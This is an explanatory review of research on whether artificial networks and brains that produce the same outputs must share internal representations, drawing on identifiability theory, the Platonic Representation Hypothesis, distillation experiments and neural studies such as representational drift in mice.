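If many different representations can produce the same outputs, it is puzzling that networks and brains so often have representations that reflect their tasks. Braun and colleagues tested whether task-specific representations improve performance on new data, resistance to noise in the inputs or resistance to noise in the weights, and found an advantage only in resistance to noise in the weights.

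Performance on new data depends on the network's outputs, and therefore on the product W₂W₁. Any Q leaves it unchanged. The same is true of noise in the inputs. If random noise of variance σ² disturbs each input, the expected error is

σ²‖W₂W₁‖²/2 + a constant

which again depends only on the product. Minimising it selects the least-squares solutions, whose representations are almost free. More generally, no test that looks only at how inputs map to outputs can favour one of two networks that compute the same function.

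Noise in the weights affects each layer separately. An error in a readout weight does more damage when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and an error in a first-layer weight does more damage when the readout weights that follow it are large. With the noise scaled to simplify the formula, the expected error over P training inputs is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant)/2P

Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². In the example with three inputs, this sum is 4 + 2 = 6 for the original network and about 200 + 100 = 300 after the change with Q = diag(10, 0.1). The minimum for any network with these outputs is 4.9, which a network reaches when its hidden layer keeps only the sum of the two input values. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which have the same output, then have the same representation, and the representation of (1,1) is twice as large. Maximizing resistance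 to weight noise therefore removes the distinction between (1,0) and (0,1), which the task does not use.

This explanation is plausible for brains, where synapses are noisy, and for artificial networks whose training penalises large weights. Braun and colleagues describe it as a bias that some systems may have, not a general principle. They argue that nobody can assume functional and representational alignment go together without a specific reason to expect robustness to weight noise.

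### Networks with ReLU units

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit, which rules out most choices of Q. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) calculated which choices remain for several common functions. With a sigmoid, which squashes activity to between 0 and 1, Q can only reorder the units. With a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, Q can also multiply each unit by any positive number, because doubling a unit's input doubles its output. The example with diag(10, 0.1) therefore works unchanged in a ReLU network, but a rotation that mixes units would not.

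Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed one layer's weights and retrained only the layers after it. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

Braun and colleagues used a larger set of changes that preserve a ReLU network's function. Besides reordering and rescaling units, an experimenter can add units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The experimenter can also change the first-layer weights in directions where the input data have no component, though this preserves the outputs only for inputs that also have no component in those directions. Added units with arbitrary incoming weights can respond to the input in ways that no linear map from the original units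 could predict, so even linear predictivity can fall below 1.

They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network of 1,024 hidden ReLU units. After ordinary training, its similarity table showed clear groups for the ten digits. They then altered the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. This match is weaker than in the linear theory, because the scores behind the predictions and the predictions for new images could both change. However, changes that preserved the network's function exactly also produced a similarity table that no longer reflected the digits.

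Noise affected these networks much as the linear theory predicts. Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starting points and applied four of the exact changes to each. With almost no noise, test error was the same for every version. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights in unused directions. Noise in the weights harmed networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the originals, though less so for duplicated units because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

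### Which solutions training reaches

The argument so far shows that networks with equal outputs and different representations exist, but Braun and colleagues deliberately leave aside how training would produce such networks. If training always led to the same one of the possible representations, all trained networks with equal outputs would have equal representations, even though the mathematics doesn't require it.

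Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a result of this kind for deep linear networks. The title refers to the hypothesis that large models converge on the same representations even when their architectures and data differ. Their proof concerns networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. Because the steps have a finite size and the batches vary, it approximately minimises both the error and the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly each example affects the weight updates. Changing a hidden layer by an invertible matrix such as Q leaves the error the same but changes the gradients. Larger activity produces larger gradients for the next layer's weights, and larger weights in the next layer produce larger gradients for the current layer's weights.

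The balance between these effects selects one representation, up to rotation and overall scale. Any hidden layer of one network then matches any hidden layer of the other, with a CKA of exactly 1, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive different invertible encodings of the same data. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment with this outcome, in which two deep linear networks trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images became aligned at every pair of layers.

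The mechanism resembles Braun and colleagues' resistance to weight noise, since both penalise outputs that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours a solution that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Two networks trained on the same inputs therefore match, but two trained on different encodings may not. This is why the smallest weights determine the similarity table in Braun and colleagues' analysis, while Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay among the things that break perfect alignment.

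Ziyin and Chuang's result also fails if the training steps are infinitely small, if the two networks learn differently transformed labels, or if one of them gets stuck before reaching the lowest error. The proof requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs. They note that CKA scores between real models are only about 0.2, far from the perfect match in their theorem. The theorem is better evidence that training can favour shared representations than that it usually produces them.

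### When the output is a full set of probabilities

Classifiers and language models usually produce a probability for every possible answer, which reveals much more about the hidden activity than a single price or label does. In these models the probability of answer y for input x is

p(y|x) = exp(z(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(z(x)·u(y′))

where z(x) is the last hidden representation, u(y) is a list of weights for answer y, and the sum runs over all answers y′. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about models of this form. It is a result about identifiability, the study of how much of a model's interior its outputs determine.

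The proof compares each answer with a reference answer, y₀. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the sum in the denominator:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = z(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀))

Suppose that z has M numbers and that M of the differences u(y) − u(y₀) point in independent directions. There are then M equations for M unknowns, so the probabilities and the weights together determine z(x). If a second model gives the same probabilities, the left-hand sides are equal, and solving for z(x) gives

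z(x) = Az′(x)

where A is one fixed table of numbers for all inputs. If the representations of the different inputs also span all M dimensions, A is invertible. These two requirements on the answers and the inputs make up the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are more possible answers than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) to choose from and a representation of at most a few thousand numbers.

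The diversity condition excludes the pair of house-price networks, because every direction in the representation now affects some probability, so the representation cannot contain irrelevant information. It does not exclude the example with Q, since A can be any invertible table. Two language models that give identical probabilities for every text must therefore match perfectly on linear predictivity at their last hidden layer, but they may still have low RSA or CKA scores.

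*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proved a related result without the diversity condition. Under suitable conditions, if one model has a regularity such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", then every model with the same output probabilities has it too.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained models never give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities, in the sense of a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, do not imply nearly matching representations.

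Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions with four answers. In the first model, the weight vectors for "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship" all have length ρ and point east, north, west and south, respectively. Each image's representation points roughly towards the vector for its own label. In the second model, the vectors for "truck" and "ship" are swapped, and the representations of truck and ship images are rotated so that they keep the same angle to their own label's vector.

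Suppose the representation of a dog image has length 1 and points exactly north. When ρ is 3, both models give "dog" a probability of 91%. The first gives "truck" 4.5% and "ship" 0.2%, and the second reverses these two values. When ρ is 18, every wrong answer has a probability below one in ten million. The least likely wrong answer still differs between the models, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence weights the difference on each answer by that answer's probability, so it falls towards zero.

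The representations do not become more similar as the outputs converge. In the first model, some dog images lie right next to some truck images, on either side of the boundary at north-west. In the second, the dog images are in the same place, but those truck images are at the south. No linear map can separate neighbouring points like this. When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulated pair of models, the divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. The same construction also produces two models with almost perfect training loss and unrelated representations.

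A similar rearrangement appeared in real training runs. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. Training can therefore produce the rearrangement, but this is weak evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, which is not small. Forcing ten classes into two dimensions also probably makes such rearrangements more common.

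A stricter comparison of outputs brings the implication back. Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so that a change from one in a million to one in a billion counts. Its main term, taken at its largest over the answers y, is the standard deviation across inputs of

log p(y|x)/ψ − log p′(y|x)/ψ′

where ψ and ψ′ measure how much each model's log-probability for y, relative to the reference answer, varies across inputs. A similar term compares the answers for a fixed input. If the whole distance is at most ε, then a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, based on their covariance, is at most 2Mε.

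That guarantee is loose. A dissimilarity of 1 already means the models are entirely different, so with 1,000 dimensions the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. But in experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer in this distance and to have more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one. Logits are the scores z(x)·u(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. The logit distance, d, is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits, after centring each model's logits so that they average zero. The mean canonical correlation between the representations is then at least

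1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the M directions they use. If that direction hardly varies, even close logits guarantee little.

They also proved that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence is enough if no answer's probability ever falls below some floor, τ. In that case

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × divergence

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the divergence is extremely small.

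Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so it can test whether equal outputs require equal representations. On an artificial dataset with seven classes, some students were trained to minimise the divergence between their outputs and the teacher's, and others to match the teacher's logits. All reached 99.9% accuracy, but the mean canonical correlation between student and teacher representations was 0.58 for the divergence-trained students and 0.999 for the logit-trained students. In another test, a teacher classified computer-generated pictures of birds, and its representation also encoded an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. Students trained on the divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier could recover the attribute from their representations only slightly more often than chance.

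The comparison is imperfect because, on both datasets, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller divergence from the teacher, so they copied its outputs better by either measure. But the students trained on the divergence still clearly matched the teacher's accuracy without matching its representation.

### Conditions that restore necessity

The theorem about probabilities covers only the last representation, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the earlier layers of their models as an open problem. Older work on when a network's function determines all its weights does cover earlier layers. As *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) recounts, Sussmann answered this question in 1992 for networks with one output and one hidden layer of tanh units, which squash activity into the range from −1 to 1. If two such networks compute the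 same function with the fewest possible units, they differ only in the order and signs of those units. Fefferman later extended this result to deeper tanh networks whose weights meet certain conditions, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) removed the need for his particular conditions.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the function a network computes determines its weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) considers networks without bias terms whose activation function is a typical polynomial of high enough degree. It proves that the function such a network computes determines its weights, up to the order of the units, exactly when the network has no inactive or duplicated units. Braun and colleagues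 added these same kinds of spare unit to their MNIST networks.

Equal outputs therefore do not require aligned representations in general, but they do under several specific conditions. These conditions allow different changes to the representation, so they guarantee a match on different measures. The table below assumes Euclidean distances for RSA and a linear connector for stitching.

| Networks with equal outputs | Changes that remain possible | Measures that must show a perfect match |
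|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear networks with no further condition | Almost any | None |
| Two-layer linear networks with the smallest weights for the same training data | Rotation and reflection | All five |
| Models with equal probabilities that meet the diversity condition, at the last hidden layer | Any invertible linear map | Linear predictivity and stitching |
| Tanh networks with no spare units | Reordering and sign flips | All five |
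| ReLU networks that meet the identifiability conditions | Reordering and positive rescaling | Linear predictivity and stitching |

The last three rows require equal outputs for every possible input, and in the probability models every probability must match as well. Separately trained networks do not come close to meeting this requirement. When Godfrey and colleagues stitched together ReLU networks trained from different random starting weights, connectors that could only reorder and rescale units reduced accuracy by up to about 10% in most layers, and unrestricted linear connectors reduced it less. If the networks met the conditions of the ReLU theorem and computed exactly the same function, their units would correspond one to one, which they evidently do not.

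## Trained networks that agree in output and differ inside

The algebra does not settle whether ordinary training produces networks with equal outputs and different representations. Researchers have found networks trained on small tasks that give the same answers but differ internally. The evidence for large models is more mixed, and some researchers argue that capable models are becoming more alike.

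### Features that predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which they controlled which features predicted the label. Each image contained one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets, two features always went together, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. A network could then label every image correctly by shape, colour or both. After training, they froze each network and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from its layers.

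When colour and shape were correlated, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, it recovered shape less well than before training. When shape and texture were correlated, training favoured shape over texture. A second type of network had the same order of preference, which matched how easily the classifier could recover each feature from an untrained network. In another experiment, networks given strings of ones and zeros relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on a harder one that was right 90% of the time.

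If every triangle is red, a network that uses only colour gives the same answers as one that uses only shape, and only something like a blue triangle would reveal the difference. Agreement on test images from the same source as the training images therefore doesn't show which feature each network represents. However, Hermann and Lampinen's networks consistently favoured the same features, so two networks trained alike on these images would probably not differ in this way. Such a difference is more likely between systems with different histories. For example, Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier findings that standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people tend to use shape.

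Networks can also differ inside when they use the same features. For example, the XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. One network might compute it by subtracting a hidden unit for "a and b" from a hidden unit for "a or b". Another might add a unit for "only a" to a unit for "only b".

| Inputs a, b | "a or b", "a and b" | "only a", "only b" | Output of both networks |
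|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network with "or" and "and" units represents the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically, and the other network represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically. No function can therefore turn either representation into the other.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Representation biases* that this variety helps explain a strange result. Networks trained on the same hard, XOR-like tasks were less similar to one another, by RSA, than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Yet the hard-task networks all solved the same tasks, which the representations of the easy-task networks did not solve.

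RSA also gives little weight to hard features. In one network that computed an easy and a hard feature perfectly, even on new inputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found similar biases from the order in which a network learns features and from how common they are in the data. The tasks were small and artificial, but the results are fairly direct evidence that ordinary training can give networks the same function and different representations.

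### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the two agree on every input in the grid. Each hidden neuron's activity across all positions can also be viewed as an image.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them to make the next generation. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used stochastic gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to copy the skull, and its image looks identical to the original.

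The hidden neurons look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons produce irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers without it.

The two networks agree on every input only while their weights are unchanged. When individual weights were varied and the image redrawn each time, one weight in the evolved network controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry.

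When Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and changed many weights at once in random directions, the trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved network's skull image still varied in meaningful ways. These results count against the objection that the trained network contains the same tidy features, mixed across neurons, and that a suitable rotation would reveal them.

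Their comparison doesn't show that two ordinary training runs would diverge this far, because only one of the two networks had ordinary training. The difference probably comes from the route each network took, since symmetry appeared among the evolved skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The comparison also covers only a few images and relies heavily on visual inspection. Kumar and colleagues suspect similar disorder in large language models, but their evidence there is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they say it is hard to tell whether its internal organisation had improved or its training had simply covered more cases.

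### One algorithm in different numbers of neurons

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between networks with the same training data and starting weights. The task was addition modulo 31, in which sums wrap around after 30 as hours do on a clock. Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons. Rescaling the learning signals so that every neuron received one of equal size spread the computation over the equivalent of 254. Both networks represented numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. Their accuracy on new sums was 99.8% and 97.6%, so their outputs were close but not identical.

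These neuron counts come from the sizes of outgoing weights, which can be rescaled without changing what a ReLU network does. Sager and colleagues therefore also used a measure unaffected by such rescaling, where 1 means that all neurons participate equally. It rose from 0.34 in the concentrated networks to 0.81 in the spread-out ones. The spread-out networks were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

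Studies of modular addition have also found evidence that networks converge on similar internal solutions. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks with different kinds of attention, the component that combines information from different parts of the input, learned different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons in hundreds of circuits and found the same algorithm and equivalent geometry in both kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one abstract algorithm that covers the various solutions. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm but use different numbers of neurons to carry it out, so whether they count as "the same inside" depends on the level at which a researcher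 compares them.

### The hypothesis that capable models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they list the ten closest items in each model's representation and calculate the share that appears on both lists. They then average this share over all items, and the result is 1 if both lists contain the same items in every case.

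Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models varied more. They then gave images to vision models and the matching Wikipedia captions to language models. Better language models had more nearest neighbours in common with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

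"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for models' representations becoming more alike. First, fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models. The paper includes this third cause because models can learn the same mapping on the training data and still develop different representations. It also expects exceptions, since a caption leaves out much of what an image contains, and a system that predicts protein structures may share little with one that drives a car.

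Later work has supported parts of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and weakened others. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that separately trained vision and language models share semantic structure that tracks human judgments. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's size can inflate its similarity scores. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between unrelated representations rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

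Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image. Correcting for them reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The corresponding correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

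Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 images to choose from, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might place a photograph of a car closest to other cars in the same pose, while the language model places its caption closest to captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the neighbour lists grew in proportion to the collection.

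They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend by replacing the short, noisy Wikipedia captions with careful descriptions. Across 21 language models, overlap with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions. It did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 images at a time, so their results do not answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

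Captions are also a source of noise, because people describe the same scene differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses several captions per scene to separate this noise from real differences between models:

measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Text reliability is 1 if every caption of a scene produces the same representation, and lower otherwise. Before correction for text reliability, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters (adjustable weights) had a higher CKA with a vision model than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on a set of video clips. Some apparent differences in how models represent a scene are therefore due to how much a caption's wording affects each model.

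Correlation-based measures also face a philosophical objection. An internal state that responds to horses, and to cows in poor light, might represent "horse" or "horse or cow in poor light". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these measures cannot settle such questions. If so, high scores would not show that two models represent the same reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to.

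### Language, vision and action

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) extended the comparison to systems that act. They trained ten simulated agents to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a small grid world. The agents learned by imitating a program that could already follow the instructions, and they learned the meanings of words only through this training. Milano and Nolfi then compared how the agents and several existing models represented the 108 possible instructions.

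With 15 neighbours per instruction, the agents' overlap with three language models and BLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was 0.66 to 0.70. These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives 0.70 to 0.73. The language models' overlap with one another was 0.83 to 0.93, and random representations scored 0.13. But 15 neighbours are a large share of 108 instructions. With a single neighbour, the agents' overlap with the same four models was only 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.006 for random representations.

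The overlap grew almost in proportion to the number of neighbours, from about 0.05 with one to 0.25 with five and 0.47 with ten. This is roughly what would happen if the agents and the language models sorted the instructions into the same groups of about twenty, but ordered the instructions within each group independently. After the best rotation, the mismatch between the agents and the models was 0.75 to 0.80, compared with about 1 for random representations. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the instructions were simple and the environment highly simplified. Their results are good evidence that the agents and the models share broad categories, but not that their representations match closely.

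### A tendency of training

Comparisons across language, vision and action provide little direct evidence on whether matching outputs require matching representations, because these systems produce different kinds of output. Comparisons within one kind of model are more relevant and show more agreement. Koepke and colleagues report RSA scores of about 0.82 between vision models from different families and 0.95 within a family. But Herbst and colleagues found that even models of the same kind shared only about half of their nearest neighbours.

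Aligned representations would not be necessary for aligned outputs even if future models converged completely, so that every pair with the same outputs had a CKA of 1. An engineer could still rescale the ReLU units in any of these models that has them, which would leave the outputs unchanged but lower the CKA between the rescaled model and the original. The causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues propose, and the pressure from noise in the weights, come from how people build and train models, and a different training method could remove or outweigh them.

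A tendency for models to form compatible representations is often enough for practical purposes, especially when the models resemble those already tested and someone can check the result. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images. The engineers did not need a guarantee of compatibility, because poor captions would have revealed a failure.

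A tendency is less useful when a system has an unusual training history, or when the exceptions are harmful and hard to notice. Sager and colleagues' two networks both do well on the same arithmetic test, but an engineer could not tell from their answers alone which one will keep working after losing some of its neurons.

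## Brains that behave alike with different neural activity

Engineers can rescale an artificial network's units and confirm that its outputs stay the same. Neuroscientists can't do this to a living brain, so they look for natural equivalents, such as animals that behave alike with different circuits, or one animal whose behaviour is stable while its neural activity changes. These cases are evidence against the claim that aligned representations are necessary for aligned outputs only if the recorded activity contributes to the behaviour, which is uncertain in several of the best-known examples.

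### Many circuits with one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small group of neurons that drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely a circuit's components must be set to produce this rhythm. They simulated 20,250,000 simplified circuits, each with three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses, by combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse.

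About four million of the simulated circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested, while the seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

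Different components can produce the same output, which biologists call degeneracy. The simulated circuits are limited evidence that aligned outputs don't require aligned representations, because the firing of their neurons is both their internal activity and their output. Two of the circuits may have very different synapses, which correspond to a network's weights, but their neurons fire in nearly the same pattern, so an investigator who recorded that firing would conclude that their representations were aligned.

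How much real lobsters vary is also uncertain. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out. Prinz and colleagues point out that real circuits must keep working when chemical signals change the properties of their neurons, which might rule out many of the simulated ones. But they also cite measurements in which the membrane currents of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

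Changing conditions can reveal differences between circuits with similar activity. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into such circuits can shift the timing of their bursts and expose differences in their connections.

### One animal with changing neurons

Representational drift is a more direct test because the activity itself changes. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The mice had to turn left or right at the end depending on whether the walls at the start were white or black. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex in five mice for about a month, tracking the same neurons from day to day.

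The mice kept performing well, but the neurons involved changed. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about whether a trial had white or black walls. Only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Driscoll and colleagues also modelled how each neuron's activity depended on the mouse's running, position and other features of the task. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had clearly depended on these features was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. Small changes in how the mice ran explained little of this.

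The mice did need this part of the brain. In a separate group, silencing it reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. However, the silencing may also have affected neighbouring areas.

An even larger change occurs in the piriform cortex, which receives signals about odours from the olfactory bulb. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented four or eight odours every eight days. The sizes of the neurons' responses in one set of measurements explained 94% of the variance (R²) in another set from the same day, but only 8% in a set from 32 days later. A linear classifier trained to identify odours from the first day's activity performed close to chance by the end.

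Schoonover and colleagues calculated how strongly the responses to each pair of odours correlated on each day. These tables of correlations also became less alike over time, and the difference approached the level they found after shuffling the odour labels. This suggests that the neurons did more than exchange roles, because an exchange would have preserved the relationships between odours, and RSA would still have found a match. However, the tables are small because they cover so few odours.

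In a further experiment, mice received an electric shock paired with one odour. They kept trying to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, but the cortical response to it drifted about as fast as the response to neutral odours. The rate was roughly one degree a day, on a scale where two unrelated patterns of activity are 90 degrees apart.

Neither study showed almost complete drift in a region that the behaviour depended on. Driscoll and colleagues showed that the behaviour depended on the region they recorded, but the activity there kept some of its original information about the task. Schoonover and colleagues found almost complete drift in piriform cortex, but did not show that the mice needed this region to recognise the odour. They point out that the olfactory bulb also sends stable odour signals to several other regions, and that the mice may have relied on those.

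Later work suggests that drift varies between regions. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses in the bulb stayed relatively stable over months, both in single neurons and in the population. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* found that a classifier identified tastes less accurately from scans of the human insula, a region that responds to taste, when its training and test data came from different days. For odours, the difference was not statistically significant.

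The drift in piriform cortex also has competing explanations. Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, model it as the result of random fluctuations in synapses, which learning partly counteracts. This would fit Schoonover and colleagues' finding that daily exposure to an odour more than halved the rate of drift. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* attributes the drift to the new neurons that the olfactory bulb acquires throughout a mouse's life. In that model, individual cells in the bulb change their responses but the population's representation of odours stays the same, while in piriform cortex both change. It is still unclear how much of the drift begins in the cortex itself.

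### Activity that the muscles do not read

Neural activity can also change without affecting behaviour because the change has no effect on the next stage. While a monkey waits to reach for a target it has seen, activity in its motor cortex changes in a way that depends on the coming movement, yet its arm stays still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Cortical activity in the null space* that during the wait, the changes in different neurons cancel out in the signal that reaches the muscles.

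Suppose a muscle responds only to the sum of two neurons' firing rates:

y = z₁ + z₂

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Preparing a strong push | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Preparing a gentle push | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Making a strong push | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Making a gentle push | 35 | 25 | 60 |

If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, it receives the same signal when one rate rises by as much as the other falls. Neuroscientists call such changes output-null, and changes in the sum output-potent. A monkey preparing a strong push and one preparing a gentle push would therefore hold equally still, even though the activity in their motor cortex differed.

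However, the two monkeys' outputs match only while they wait. Once they move, one pushes harder than the other, partly because their preparatory activity differed. A 2024 review, *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space*, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation even though it does not drive the muscles directly. If "output" includes both the waiting and the movement, the monkeys' outputs differ, so they are not a counterexample to necessity. A counterexample under that definition would need a difference in activity that never affects the muscles.

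Some researchers also doubt the null-space account. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that it appears to contradict some earlier results. The standard explanation had been that preparatory activity is a version of the activity that causes movement, but too weak to trigger it. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a region that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory firing there predicted the eye movement, which is evidence against the null-space account for this region. They suggest instead that the region controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity can rise in advance without moving the eyes.

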